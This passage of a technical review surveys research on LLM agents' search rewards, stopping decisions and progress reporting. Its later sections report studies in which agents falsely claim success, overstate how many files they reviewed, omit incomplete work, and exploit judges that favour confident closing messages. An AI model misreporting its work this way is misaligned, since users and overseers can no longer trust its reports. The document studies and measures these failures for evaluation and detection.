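The results are nevertheless encouraging. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, the Proof-of-Use agent scored 68.3 for word overlap, compared with 61.2 for a rival that had the same tools but was rewarded only for format and answers. The rival sent 94.6% of its calls to web search and rarely opened a page, while the Proof-of-Use agent spread its calls more evenly. On a set of biomedical questions, adding an irrelevant tool lowered the Proof-of-Use agent's score from 45.6 to 43.9, and that of a rival trained with fewer tools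 from 38.9 to 31.8. The Proof-of-Use agent had learned from example runs by GPT-5 before reinforcement learning. Training on those examples alone produced a weak agent, but they may still have contributed to the final result.

### Where these rewards fall short

IG-Search and IGPO need a known correct answer. Liang and colleagues suggest using the most common answer among the agent's own attempts instead. *Self-Induced Outcome Potential* (2026), which also takes its targets from the agent's attempts, warns that this can reward an answer just because many attempts agree on it. If the model has a persistent false belief, training would favour searches that strengthen it.

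Even confidence in the correct answer can rise for bad reasons. The vague search in the film example led to a list of notable directors from the 1990s. If that list had included Robert Zemeckis, it would probably have raised the probability of the right name without showing who directed the winning film. *Dr. Free* (2026), which uses a similar measure to choose training questions, guards against this by crediting a question only if the full evidence makes the answer more likely than each of several shortcuts does.

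Ruling out a wrong lead is harder to reward. If an agent has k equally likely candidates for a one-token answer and a search eliminates a wrong one, the log-probability of the correct answer rises by at most log(k / (k − 1)). This gain is 0.69 with two candidates and 0.41 with three, and the latter falls inside IG-Search's dead zone, so it gets no reward. Yet an agent that starts with ten candidates may have to eliminate most of them one by one.

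A search that turns up a wrong lead can lose reward. In an example from *Self-Induced Outcome Potential*, a search that returned documents about the wrong person scored −1.45, and the next search, which found the right one, scored only 0.20. *Optimizing Agentic Reasoning with Retrieval via Synthetic Semantic Information Gain Reward* (2026) gives −0.915 to a search that found a song instead of a magazine with the same name, and presents this penalty as a success because the result was misleading. The penalty is reasonable if the agent believes the result. But if the agent notices the mix-up and writes a better query, the failed search helped it find the answer.

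Most of the tests also use short factual questions, usually with a fixed copy of Wikipedia as the source. A request such as "Has order 4471 shipped? If not, cancel it" has no single answer to score, because the right response depends on the shipment record. A developer could instead measure confidence in the correct tool call, but this would require knowing the correct call for each possible record, and it was not done in any of these experiments.

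## Controlled tests of when an agent should finish

A good search helps only if the agent detects when it has what it needs. Researchers often can't tell from a run's log whether the agent stopped at the right moment, so they have built tests where they know the true state of the task and can compare it with the agent's decision.

### What a reward model must check

When an agent finishes and reports success, a reward model has four questions to answer:

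1. Has the agent dealt with every part of the request?
2. Does each claim in its message rest on a valid observation about the right order, person and date?
3. Do the changes the user asked for exist in the environment?
4. Is there no step left whose expected benefit exceeds its penalty?

The early run on order 4471 passes only the second check. An agent that is right to give up can't pass the check on changes, so the reward model mainly has to judge whether any step is still worth taking.

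Checking the environment matters because an agent can get nearly every step right and still not produce the result. *Are We There Yet?* (2026), a study of desktop agents for blind users, describes agents that were asked to save a Word document as a PDF and that opened the export menu and selected PDF, but never clicked the final Save button.

For any step other than finishing, the reward model has to judge whether the task was already done. In one Excel run from the same study, the agent created a new sheet and then kept clicking the new-sheet button, adding extra sheets. Each click worked, so a scorer that checked only whether actions succeeded would have approved them all. Stopping too early, acting without effect and repeating actions together accounted for 410 of the 2,148 attempts that completed only part of a task.

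### Formal definitions of the two errors

*Diagnosing with Insights* (Bi, Gao and colleagues, 2026) defines ten kinds of agent failure as conditions on the record of a run. The paper's tool, AgentScope, turns the record into a graph of steps and asks a language model a narrow yes-or-no question for each condition.

For premature termination, the tool extracts the requirements for ending, endReq, from the history H. The run ended prematurely if

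not goalMet(last output, endReq(H))

where goalMet is the model's verdict on whether the output meets the requirements.

The condition for missing termination, which Bi and colleagues call a termination miss, starts from a final output n_f and the set N_post of the agent's later steps. The agent failed to stop if, for some final output,

N_post is not empty, and continued(n_f, N_post)

where continued is the verdict that the agent went on reasoning or calling tools. A third condition, the step loop, holds when a block of k steps repeats the k steps just before it without progress.

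These definitions are easy to test but incomplete. The definition of premature termination depends on whether the output meets the requirements, not on whether a useful step remained. An agent that correctly gives up on an impossible task could therefore count as terminating prematurely, while an agent that falsely reports a cancellation might not.

A termination miss can begin only after the agent has given its answer. In the late run on order 4471, the task is complete at step 3 but the agent doesn't answer until step 7, so the redundant lookups in between don't count as a termination miss. They probably don't count as a step loop either, because steps 4 and 5 (`find_order`, `get_shipment`) differ from steps 6 and 7 (`find_order`, `finish`).

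Bi and colleagues tested AgentScope on 303 failed runs, which they made by inserting a failure of a known type into successful runs. With GPT-5.1 as the underlying model and no reference solution, AgentScope found the exact step of the failure in 31.4% of the runs and included the right type among its findings in 45.9%. For a single prompt that listed the same failure types, the figures were 3.6% and 18.2%. These results combine all ten types, so they don't show how well the tool detects bad endings.

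### Ending without success

When a task is impossible, the best an agent can do is say so promptly. According to Liu's *When May an Agent Stop?* (2026), *Agentic Abstention* (Luo, Wen and Wang, 2026) models an agent whose goal may be out of reach as making a sequence of choices among answering, gathering information and abstaining.

Cheng, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?*, measured how often agents make the right choice. They had three models attempt tasks from four benchmarks, including BFCL and τ-bench, and noted which tools every successful run had used. They then removed those tools to create 1,036 tasks that should be impossible. Two annotators examined 283 of these tasks and confirmed that 94.7% were impossible.

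Before starting each task, the agent had to judge whether it had the tools it needed, and reply with a stop signal if it didn't. The false-continue rate is the share of impossible tasks on which it went ahead. GPT-5.5 had the lowest average rate of nine models, at 23.5%, and Qwen3.5-9B the highest, at 73.9%. Going ahead used 2.3 to 5 times as many tokens as stopping.

Skill at the original tasks did not reliably predict whether an agent would stop when a task was impossible. DeepSeek-V4-Pro completed 59.6% of the original tasks, compared with 51.1% for GPT-5.5, but went ahead on 54.6% of the impossible ones.

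Using one model to plan and another to act reduced the false-continue rate to between 2.6% and 19.6%. Cheng and colleagues suggest that the planner detects a missing tool when it lists what the task requires. As with ToolSandbox's impossible tasks, though, a low rate is an improvement only if the same pair of models still attempts the tasks it can do.

The measure is also strict, because anything other than an explicit stop counts as going ahead. The largest Llama model often called no tools but offered partial answers or suggestions, which a user might have found helpful.

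The paper reports that models correctly completed between 223 and 678 of the impossible tasks, and suggests that they had memorised the answers. This finding is doubtful because, for all nine models, the count equals the number of tasks on which the model went ahead. The counts seem to include every run that didn't stop, whether or not its answer was right.

In these tests, the agent could see the obstacle in its list of tools. But an agent without permission to cancel order 4471 would find out only when `cancel_order` returned an error. The tests don't measure how well an agent decides whether such an error is temporary.

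When an agent says that it lacks information, AgentScope checks whether the information appears in the earlier steps. It records "insufficient context" if the information is absent and "context miss" if the agent overlooked it. But an agent might stop after step 1 and say that it can't tell whether order 4471 has shipped. The information is absent from the record, but `get_shipment` would have supplied it. A reward model therefore also has to check whether an available tool could find the missing information.

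### Making the agent prove that it has finished

Liu proposes that an agent should not be able to end a run on its own word. In evidence-carrying termination, the agent proposes an ending and a fixed program approves it only if the evidence supports every required claim. The method uses three documents:

- The task contract lists the required parts of the answer, called slots. It also sets the calculations the agent may use, the entities and dates the evidence must cover, and how many pieces of evidence each slot needs. The agent can't change it.
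- The evidence record holds a receipt for each tool call, with its arguments, its response, whether it succeeded and what it covers.
- The certificate is the agent's proposal. For each slot it gives a value, the receipts behind it and the calculation that produces it.

Suppose the contract for order 4471 has two slots, one for the shipping status and one for confirmation of the cancellation. In the complete run, the agent's certificate would give "not shipped" with the receipt from step 2, and "cancelled" with the receipt from step 3. The calculation simply copies both values from the receipts.

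The program makes these checks in order:

1. The certificate belongs to this task and this evidence record. To confirm this, the program compares digests, which are short codes computed from the contents of a document that change if the contents do.
2. No receipts conflict, every required slot is present, and the agent has added no forbidden ones.
3. Each cited receipt exists, and its call succeeded and passed validation.
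4. The receipts cover the right entity, attribute and dates, and there are as many as the contract requires.
5. The contract allows the calculation.
6. Repeating the calculation gives the stated value, within any tolerance that the contract allows.

If every check passes, the run ends. Otherwise the program returns "continue" with the reasons, which the agent can use to fix the problem. The table shows how the checks apply to several possible endings for order 4471.

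| Proposed ending | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Complete run | complete | every check passes |
| Agent reports only that the order has not shipped | continue | the cancellation slot is missing |
| Agent cites a cancellation that never took place | continue | the receipt doesn't exist |
| Agent cancels order 4417 and cites that receipt | continue | the receipt covers the wrong order |
| Agent cites a `cancel_order` call that returned an error | continue | the call did not succeed |
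| Late run | complete | the checks ignore wasted steps |

The method therefore addresses premature termination and false success, but not missing termination. It also relies on the receipts being correct. If `cancel_order` wrongly returned a confirmation, the program would approve the ending while the order stayed open. A contract could guard against this by requiring a fresh lookup after the cancellation, which would make the debatable step 4 of the late run a required step.

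The customer's "if not" is harder to express. The contract comes before the run, when nobody knows whether the order has shipped, and none of the calculations Liu lists is an if-then rule. A developer would need to extend the language or choose between two contracts once the shipping status is known.

The method can certify that data are missing if the contract allows this and the relevant values are all empty. It can't certify that a task is impossible. If the agent lacks permission to cancel the order, the program keeps returning "continue", and a separate rule must detect that the agent is stuck.

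### The static and live tests

Liu's static test used 48 synthetic tasks of six kinds, such as looking up a value, adding figures and comparing two periods. For each task, Liu prepared one sound ending and eight faulty ones. The faults included a missing slot, evidence about the wrong entity, a forged receipt, an altered value and an error inside an apparently successful response. After setting aside 12 tasks for development, Liu tested each method on 288 faulty endings and 36 sound ones.

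| Method | Faulty endings approved, of 288 | Sound endings refused, of 36 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's own completion signal | 252 | 0 |
| Agent's check of its own work | 252 | 0 |
| Existing termination critic | 252 | 0 |
| Judge model reading the whole trace | 56 | 18 |
| Comparison with the correct final result | 144 | 0 |
| Evidence-carrying termination | 0 | 0 |

The gap between 0 and 252 exaggerates the benefit. The critic, a component of existing agent software, decided every case in this test using its quick built-in rules, without calling a language model. Liu also chose faults that match the requirements the program checks, and acknowledges this in the paper.

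The judge model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, is a more demanding comparison. It read the whole trace but still approved 56 faulty endings and rejected half of the sound ones. An agent controlled by this judge would sometimes stop too early and sometimes take needless extra steps. A newer model might do better.

The check that compared answers with the correct result still approved half of the faulty endings, presumably because those endings gave the right answer with inadequate evidence. Whether such an ending should count as an error depends on the use. A customer may not mind a correct answer with a bad citation, but rewarding an agent for such answers will also reward guessing.

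Liu then removed one check at a time. Without the check for missing slots, the program approved all 36 endings with that fault. When it no longer repeated the calculations, it approved every ending with altered values. Removing the check that a receipt exists made no difference, because other checks caught the forgeries.

In the live test, agents could respond to the verdict and keep working. Liu started each of 24 new tasks from two points, one where the agent was ready to finish and one where it still lacked something it could obtain. With four methods and three repetitions, this made 576 runs. Each run allowed at most four decisions and three more tool calls. The main analysis left out two tasks that tested whether the receipts could be trusted.

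| Method | Premature endings, of 66 incomplete starts | Supported completions, of 132 runs | Sound endings refused, of 66 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing critic with its full controller | 40 | 92 | 0 |
| Judge model reading the whole trace | 18 | 64 | 21 |
| Evidence-carrying termination | 0 | 97 | 0 |

Premature endings fell from 40 to none, a large drop, in a test where the agent wrote its own proposals. Supported completions rose by only five in 132 runs, which could be due to chance. In the other 35 runs, evidence-carrying termination prevented a premature ending, but the agent still didn't reach a supported completion. Those agents probably used up their four decisions before they found what was missing.

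The method also did well on three kinds of fault that were not in the static test. It ended none of its 18 runs prematurely, while the critic's controller ended six too early. It used 0.9 more decisions, about 4,650 more tokens and 2.3 more seconds per run than the controller, and cost about a quarter of a cent more.

Writing the contracts takes more effort. Each of Liu's synthetic tasks has a definite set of slots, but a request to plan a weekend or improve a report does not. If the contract's author leaves out a requirement, the agent can miss it too and still pass.

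### Reaching the goal and declaring it

Liu's tests begin when the agent proposes to finish, but an agent may also complete the task and never propose to finish. In *Done, But Not Sure*, Chen, Fang and colleagues (2026) score completing the task and proposing to finish separately. Their agents move around simulated homes, see only a first-person camera image and receive no confirmation that an action worked. Every run should end with the agent reporting, for example, that it has succeeded or failed, or that a door is open.

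Each run gets two scores. The first records whether the home ends in the required state, and the second also requires a report that matches that state. The table shows counts for seven of the models, each over the same 1,000 runs.

| Model | Goal reached | Goal reached and correctly reported | Goal reached, no report | False claims of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 577 | 564 | 4 | 225 |
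| Qwen3.6-27B | 467 | 378 | 72 | 165 |
| Doubao-Seed-1.8 | 404 | 371 | 17 | 353 |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 399 | 174 | 201 | 49 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 392 | 189 | 166 | 153 |
| GPT-5.4 | 292 | 247 | 4 | 302 |
| Claude-Sonnet-4 | 252 | 211 | 15 | 650 |

Doubao and InternVL reached the goal about equally often, but Doubao correctly reported reaching it more than twice as often. InternVL mostly kept moving until it ran out of steps, like the chemistry agents that never answered. Claude-Sonnet-4 instead reported success in 650 of the 748 runs in which it had not reached the goal.

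When agents reported correctly, they usually did so within two steps of reaching the goal. Agents that didn't report by then tended not to report at all. A crude fix would be to end every run with a claim of success, although the agent would then never report failure. This would have raised InternVL's score from 17.4% to 29.1% but lowered Claude-Sonnet-4's from 21.1% to 16.0%.

In the ten models examined most closely, between 65% and 88% of the false claims, depending on the model, came when the agent had made no progress at all. A reward model could easily reject these if it had access to the state of the home, but not from the agent's message alone.

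Chen and colleagues also tested whether clumsy movement caused the bad endings. They told the agents when an object was out of reach or an obstacle blocked the way, but not whether the task was complete. Gemini's rate of reaching the goal rose by 13.9 percentage points, and its rate of correctly reporting success rose by 13.0, so it reported nearly all the additional successes. Claude-Sonnet-4 became less hasty, with false reports falling by 23 points, but it didn't get much better at recognising success, since runs without a report rose by 8.5 points and correct endings by only 0.9.

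If an agent honestly reports a justified failure, the report counts as accurate, but the run still scores zero because the goal is unmet. Some errors may also come from the answer format. For example, RoboBrain2.5-4B got no credit on tasks that asked whether something was open or switched on, because it always answered "success" or "fail".

Newer models make fewer of these mistakes in a similar setting. *CodeActionBench* (Lyu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 25 tasks with a simulated two-armed robot, with three attempts at each. An agent ends an attempt by calling `done` and stating whether it succeeded, and a hidden program checks the result.

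| Outcome | GPT-6 Astra in Codex CLI | Claude Opus 5 in the benchmark's software | Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeded and reported success | 54 of 55 | 36 of 37 | 30 of 34 |
| Failed and reported failure | 14 of 20 | 14 of 38 | 12 of 41 |
| Failed but reported success | 3 of 20 | 13 of 38 | 11 of 41 |
| Failed and made no report | 3 of 20 | 11 of 38 | 18 of 41 |

When GPT-6 Astra reported success, it was right 54 times out of 57, or 95%. Claude Opus 5 was right 73% of the time with either software. Lyu and colleagues count attempts without a report separately because they all ended at a limit on calls or time and so don't show what the agent believed. Because the software differs, the table compares complete systems and not just models.

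### Stopping early to save steps

An agent that is stuck can avoid wasted steps by stopping before the step limit, but it may give up on a task it would have completed. *Runaway is Ashamed, But Helpful* (Lu, Ding and colleagues, 2025) measured this trade-off with four open models in household tasks, science experiments, a grid world and two sets of games.

The tests covered two ways to make agents stop. The intrinsic method adds an instruction to the agent's prompt that lets it write "EXIT" when it has finished or sees no prospect of progress. In the extrinsic method, the same model answers a separate yes-or-no question about whether to stop after every step. Reasons to stop include repeated actions, a lack of progress and signs that the task is complete.

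The extrinsic method saved many steps, but the drop in success rate varied widely. The last column of this table shows the average number of steps saved per task divided by the drop in success rate.

| Model and tasks | Success rate, without and with early exit (%) | Average steps, without and with | Steps saved per success lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, household | 23.1, 20.9 | 33.4, 9.6 | about 1,100 |
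| Llama 70B, household | 76.1, 70.2 | 19.0, 13.4 | about 95 |
| Llama 8B, grid world | 41.1, 16.1 | 27.1, 6.6 | about 80 |
| Llama 70B, science | 34.4, 27.8 | 31.4, 17.4 | about 210 |
| Mistral 24B, science | 15.6, 3.3 | 36.9, 9.5 | about 220 |

Lu and colleagues describe the losses as minor, which fits the smaller Llama model on household tasks but not in the grid world, where it lost more than half of its successes. Whether early exit is worthwhile depends on the penalty for each step. If the penalty is 0.02 of a success, as in the earlier stopping-rule example, saving 50 steps makes up for one lost success, and early exit is worthwhile in all five cases. If the penalty is 0.01, making up for a lost success takes 100 saved steps, and early exit is no longer worthwhile for the larger Llama model on household tasks or the smaller one in the grid world.

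Requiring both methods to agree before the agent leaves usually preserved more successes but saved fewer steps. The larger Llama model even improved on household tasks, from 76.1% to 80.6%, a gain of six tasks out of 134. Lu and colleagues suggest that the changed prompt may have altered the agent's behavior.

They also propose two measures for comparing exit rules. Redundancy steps are the steps after the last new subgoal, and progress degradation is the progress lost compared with a run without early exit. A successful run has zero redundancy steps by definition, even if the agent wasted time earlier. Progress degradation counts losses but not gains, so ordinary variation between runs looks like harm. With both early-exit methods combined, the larger Llama model's average progress on household tasks rose from 81.1% to 84.0%, yet its progress degradation was 5.8%.

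Leaving early is more useful if another agent can take over. Lu and colleagues let Mistral 24B work on the household tasks until the extrinsic method stopped it, then gave the remaining steps to Llama 70B. Within the same limit of 40 steps, this solved over 10% more tasks than Mistral did alone. Llama 70B is much better at these tasks, so handing over at any point would probably have produced some of the gain. Comparing this with a hand-over after a fixed number of steps would show how much the timing contributed.

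## What records of agent runs show about claims of progress and completion

Most of the agent frameworks described earlier use the model's output to decide when to end a run, so it matters whether agents describe their progress accurately. Researchers have checked this by comparing agents' reports with the state of a database, the files the agents opened or the measured effect of their work. Some used ordinary runs, while others selected problem cases or built tasks that make misreporting likely, so the rates of misreporting they found aren't directly comparable.

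### Progress reports during a task

Wang and colleagues, who surveyed those frameworks, also had agents report their progress on τ²-bench's telecom tasks. Every message to the customer had to end with one of four tags, which meant that the agent:

- was still gathering information;
- was about to act but had changed nothing yet;
- had changed something but not finished;
- had nothing left to do.

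A program found the correct tag by replaying the conversation up to that point in a fresh copy of the environment and reading its state. The first two stages look the same in that state, so the program accepted either of their tags until the first change.

Four of the eleven models that ran the full set of tasks usually left out the tag. The table shows how often four of the other seven chose the right tag.

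| Model | Before acting (%) | Mid-task (%) | After completion (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.5 (range) | 90.6–99.4 | 5.8–11.5 | 87.3–88.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, formatting removed | 95.5 | 42.3 | 67.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra, formatting removed | 99.6 | 100.0 | 48.1 |

Five models did worst in the middle of the task. Of the wrong tags they chose there, 82–90% named a stage the agent had already left. The rest indicated completion too early, which is the more dangerous mistake if software relies on the agent's report to end the run.

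The wording of the tags may explain some of the errors. The tag for the second stage is "READY", and an agent about to make its next change could reasonably call itself ready, even though its instructions reserve that tag for when nothing has changed. An agent can also complete a task despite using wrong tags, as GPT-5.5 did in one run where both of its mid-task tags were wrong.

GPT-6 Astra wrapped its replies in a data format that the strict version of the scoring program rejected, so its official score was zero at every stage. With the wrapping removed, its mid-task answers were always right, but it often failed to report that it had finished. Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5 showed a similar pattern.

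When these three models chose a wrong tag after completion, it always named an earlier stage. The errors were concentrated in runs where the agent had handed the customer over to a human, or where the customer had not yet confirmed that the problem was solved. Some of this caution seems sensible, because the customer operates the phone in the telecom tasks. The agent may not know that the last fix worked until the customer tells it, while the program that assigns the correct tag can read the state directly.

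### Missing reports and wrong reports

In a natural conversation, researchers can't choose when a report is due. Wang and colleagues therefore built a companion test, StageIF, from 12 scripted tasks in scheduling and customer support. Each script fixes everything the agent has said and done so far, and includes four points where a report is due and one where the agent should call a tool without reporting. The test distinguishes four kinds of failure: calling a tool instead of reporting, leaving out the report, formatting it wrongly and naming the wrong stage.

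Six of the seven models in the main test were significantly more likely to give a correct report when the task was finished than before. The gap was largest for a Qwen3.5 model, which reported correctly 97.9% of the time at that point but 2.9% when one step was done and another remained.

In most of these failures, the agent omitted the report or made a tool call instead. Reports of the wrong stage accounted for at most 13.6 percentage points at any checkpoint, whereas on τ²-bench they were the main problem for models that usually included the tag. The difference between a missing report and a wrong one matters to a grader. If the user wants to move a meeting and notify the participants, an agent that moves the meeting and immediately sends the notifications has skipped a required report, but it has told the user nothing false and is doing the work.

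Telling the models the true stage closed at most about a sixth of the gap, so misjudging the stage probably wasn't the main obstacle. The actions still available to the agents had a larger effect on their claims. In another test, when the researchers removed a tool the agent needed and assigned the unfinished step to another system, false reports of completion rose from 6.2% to 64.4% of checkpoints. The agents may have meant that their own part was done, but software reading those reports would have marked an unfinished task as complete.

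Wang and colleagues also ran eight models on the scripted tasks from start to finish. The completion rate was 13.0 percentage points lower when the software used progress tags to decide whether to continue than when it stopped at the first reply without a tool call. Missing tags stopped 22.7% of the runs, while premature claims of completion stopped 1.6%. The two versions also had different instructions, so the stopping rule may not explain the whole difference.

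StageIF is limited because its scenarios are invented and the models continue conversations they didn't write. Conversation length and the available actions also change with the stage of the task, so the test can't show which of the three causes the drop in the middle.

### Claims of success that the database contradicts

A false report at the end of a run can leave the user with a problem nobody knows about. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) gives the example of an airline agent that says it has processed a $686 refund when the database has no record of one.

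Advani first examined 9,876 published runs on τ²-bench by models from eight families. The benchmark's check of the final state identified 1,730 failures. A program searched the agent's closing message for phrases claiming success, such as "successfully", and phrases admitting failure, such as "I'm unable". By this measure, 36% of the failed runs were false successes, 44% were honest failures and the rest were unclear. The share of failures that were false successes ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for a Qwen3 model trained to reason at length.

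The phrase search doesn't check whether the statement it matches is false. If a customer asked for two cancellations, an agent that made only one and truthfully reported it could still count as a false success. A manual check of 200 failed runs agreed with 91.5% of the labels, so such cases are probably a minority.

The rate also varied by type of task. False success made up 45% of failures on airline tasks and 48% on retail tasks, but only 3% on telecom tasks. Advani suggests that telecom customers may prevent it because they can check the phone themselves. Telecom is the only domain where customers can do this, and it has only 15 cases, so other differences between the tasks could explain the low rate.

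On AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday tasks in apps for email, payments and shopping, the agent's claim is easier to identify because the agent writes "success" or "fail" into a database. Of 1,879 failed runs with such an entry, the agent had written "success" in 1,425 (75.8%). The share ranged from 67% for LLaMA-3 to 89% for DeepSeekCoder.

The 75.8% figure covers only two of the four agent designs in the data. The other two always wrote "success" when they finished, so their entries were uninformative. Advani also left out 3,120 runs in which the agent stopped without writing a status. The remaining runs came from four older model families, including GPT-4o and GPT-4-Turbo, so the figure is not an estimate for current agents.

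### Judges and confident endings

Developers often use a judge model to read a run and decide whether the agent succeeded. Advani tested five judges with five prompts on 295 of the τ²-bench runs. The score was how often a judge rated a false success as more likely to have failed than a real success, so guessing would score 0.5. The best combination, Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the agent's closing message hidden, scored 0.64. The same judge scored 0.58 when the message was included. Giving it the benchmark's full task specification didn't raise the score above 0.64.

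Three judges that Advani examined tended to believe closing messages that claimed success. On a scale from 0 to 1, they scored completion 0.27 to 0.36 higher for runs with such messages than for runs whose messages admitted failure, regardless of what had happened in the run. The judges also compared pairs of failed runs in which one closing message claimed success and the other admitted failure. They picked the run with the false claim as more likely to have failed only 18–30% of the time, although a judge that looked only at the outcome would have no reason to favour either.

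If a developer used these judges to provide rewards, an agent that failed would usually get a higher reward for claiming success than for admitting failure. This adds to the problem Fan and colleagues found, that judges labeled too many individual steps as positive.

The judges scored at most 0.54 on AppWorld, although they saw only the sequence of calls and had no closing message to mislead them. They tended to treat long sequences as a sign of success, even when the agent had only read data.

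A simple classifier trained on the words in past runs did much better, scoring about 0.83 on new τ²-bench tasks. The 10% of runs it flagged as most suspicious included 72% of the false successes, compared with 13% for the best judge, though half of the flagged runs were successful. Its score fell to 0.70 or less when Advani trained it on airline tasks and tested it on retail tasks, or the reverse. The classifier could help people decide which runs to inspect, but using it to assign rewards would be risky because it also learns from the agent's wording. When Advani rewrote honest admissions of failure in a confident style, 20–25% of the verdicts changed, for both the classifier and the judges.

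### Claiming to have read every file

An agent can also misstate how much work it did, whether or not the result is good. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos et al., 2026) introduces OverclaimBench, which measures this by asking agents to review collections of files. In one of its five scenarios, the agent must check whether a payments service is ready for release. All the files fit within each model's context window, so no agent had to skip any for lack of space.

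A file counts as touched if at least one line unique to it appears in what the agent's tools return. This is a lenient test, since an agent can pass it with one line of a long file. If an agent left any file untouched, a judge model compared its final report with the list of untouched files and chose one of three labels:

- admission, if the report disclosed that the review was incomplete;
- omission, if it didn't mention the gap;
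- explicit overclaim, if it falsely claimed a complete review.

Smyth and colleagues call the last two misleading. In the release check, for example, an agent that skipped ten files but wrote that it had read the whole repository would be overclaiming, even if it judged the release correctly.

Agents left at least one file untouched in 67.9% of 1,140 runs across 12 models. Of those incomplete reviews, 52.8% were explicit overclaims and 27.5% were omissions. The table shows results for five models, each over 100 runs.

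| Model | All files touched | Admission | Omission | Explicit overclaim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 47 | 13 | 1 | 39 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 43 | 10 | 5 | 42 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41 | 3 | 22 | 34 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 39 | 25 | 0 | 36 |
| Grok-4.6 | 18 | 20 | 54 | 8 |

Grok-4.6 rarely made a false claim, but it usually didn't disclose that its review was incomplete. A grader that checked only for false statements would rate it the most honest of the five agents. The prompts had asked every agent to explain the scope of its review, so this omission also violated the instructions.

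The researchers had planted defects in the files. Agents that touched every file missed 32.4% of them, while agents that overclaimed missed 58.2%. Agents that admitted an incomplete review missed the most, 76.8%, but the admission gave their users reason to look further.

When Smyth and colleagues required six of the models to delegate part of the review to other agents, the agents more often touched every file, but they still reported half of the incomplete reviews as complete.

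Smyth and colleagues designed the scenarios to make thorough review demanding, because simpler ones didn't reliably produce misreporting. They refined the scenarios mainly by testing them on Claude Opus, which may have put that model or its provider at a disadvantage. The results show that current agents often misreport long, tedious reviews, but they don't measure how often agents misreport everyday work.

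### Reports on real software work

*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest thing to an estimate of how often coding agents make unfaithful claims in ordinary use. The researchers randomly sampled sessions from SWE-chat, a collection of real conversations between developers and coding agents, and took one report from each session where they could. They call a claim unfaithful if the agent's records contradict it or if it goes beyond what the records establish. Of 435 work reports, 162 (37.2%) contained at least one unfaithful claim, and 100 contained two or more.

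Not all of these claims concern completion, and some do little harm. The definition also covers errors such as a wrong count or an unsupported explanation of a bug. Yang and colleagues don't present 37.2% as an estimate for the whole collection. The true share in their sample could be higher, because when the records were too incomplete to settle a doubtful claim, they counted the report as free of unfaithful claims. The developers chose to publish their logs, so they may not be typical.

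Yang and colleagues examined a separate set of 339 claims that agents admitted were wrong or unsupported after users challenged them. Of these, 69.3% overstated the success of the work. The set contains only problems that someone noticed, so it shows which kinds of error lead to such admissions, not how often agents make them.

In one case, a developer asked an agent to update a pull request, which is a proposed change to a shared project. The agent merged the changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result and reported "Done." It had done every step it listed, but it had uploaded the work to the main repository, while the pull request tracked another contributor's copy. The pull request therefore hadn't changed, and the developer noticed only because the page still showed conflicts.

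Yang and colleagues also built a tool, FaithDetector, that breaks a report into claims and compares each one with the agent's records. It caught 87.0% of the unfaithful claims in the sampled reports. When simply asked whether it could find any, the same model, GPT-6 Astra, caught 59.7% and raised more false alarms. A judge's accuracy evidently depends a good deal on how it checks, though these results aren't directly comparable with Advani's, whose judges were older and had a different task.

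### Stopping with only a hypothesis

An agent can also describe its progress accurately and still stop far too early. For *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected 800 runs in which agents had to carry out a research project from the first idea to a finished report. In one, an agent using Qwen3.7-Max stopped after four turns and about 65 seconds. It had written a hypothesis, a rejected alternative and a description of the results that would disprove the hypothesis. It then said it had completed the first stage and was ready for the next instruction. It had run no experiments and scored zero.

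A check for false claims would find nothing wrong with that message. The agent had behaved as if it were in a conversation, but no user was there to reply. In another run, the same model started a forecasting job in the background and ended its turn by asking what to focus on next. The software shut down the job before it finished. Fei and colleagues chose both runs as illustrations, so they can't be used to estimate how common such endings are.

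Far more often, the agent identified a serious flaw while reviewing its own work but delivered the report without fixing it. This happened in 660 of the 800 runs (82.5%). An automated judge assigned these labels, and Fei and colleagues consider this category less certain than others. Still, an agent's own notes may contain the best evidence against its conclusion, so a grader shouldn't discard them.

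### Changes that sound like progress

Some agents work in a loop for days or weeks, trying to improve something step by step. *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (Park and Choi, 2026) tested such an agent on a website's sign-up pages. In each cycle the agent made a change, and an evaluator decided whether to keep it. A simulation of users, hidden from the agent, counted the sign-ups.

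In all 54 cycles of the main test, the agent predicted that its change would increase sign-ups. In 56% of them, sign-ups stayed the same or fell. A sensible change can turn out badly, so the errors don't show that the agent was dishonest. But an evaluator can't use predictions that are always positive to decide which changes to keep.

In one run, the evaluator simply accepted the agent's claims, and the agent's record listed all six of its changes as improvements. The first three raised sign-ups from 33 to 104, mainly by removing unnecessary steps and adding a clear button. The next three added a testimonial and similar material, and sign-ups fell to 91.

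A stronger model then acted as evaluator. It read the full files, the latest change and its own past verdicts, with instructions to be critical. Even so, 44% of the changes it accepted reduced sign-ups, and it rejected 37.5% of the real improvements. The second task was to meet five requirements that anyone could check in the files, such as including an email field. On that task, the same evaluator accepted every useful change and no useless ones. It could assess the pages accurately, but it could not predict from the files how the simulated users would respond.

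Park and Choi ran each version only three times, and the size of the effect depends on how they programmed the simulated users. They also describe a real web service where an agent judged its own work for six weeks. It accepted all 57 cycles it evaluated, while visits, sign-ups and payments stayed flat or at zero. That case inspired the experiment but had no comparison group.

### Comparing the rates

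The headline figures from these studies have different denominators, as the table shows.

| Source | Finding | Rate | Runs or reports included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Report contains an unfaithful claim | 162 of 435 (37.2%) | Sample of real coding sessions |
| Advani, τ²-bench | Agent falsely claims success | 616 of 1,730 (35.6%) | Failed benchmark runs |
| Advani, AppWorld | Agent falsely claims success | 1,425 of 1,879 (75.8%) | Failed runs with a stated result, from two agent designs |
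| Smyth and colleagues | Report is misleading about coverage | 622 of 774 (80.4%) | Incomplete reviews on tasks built to be demanding |
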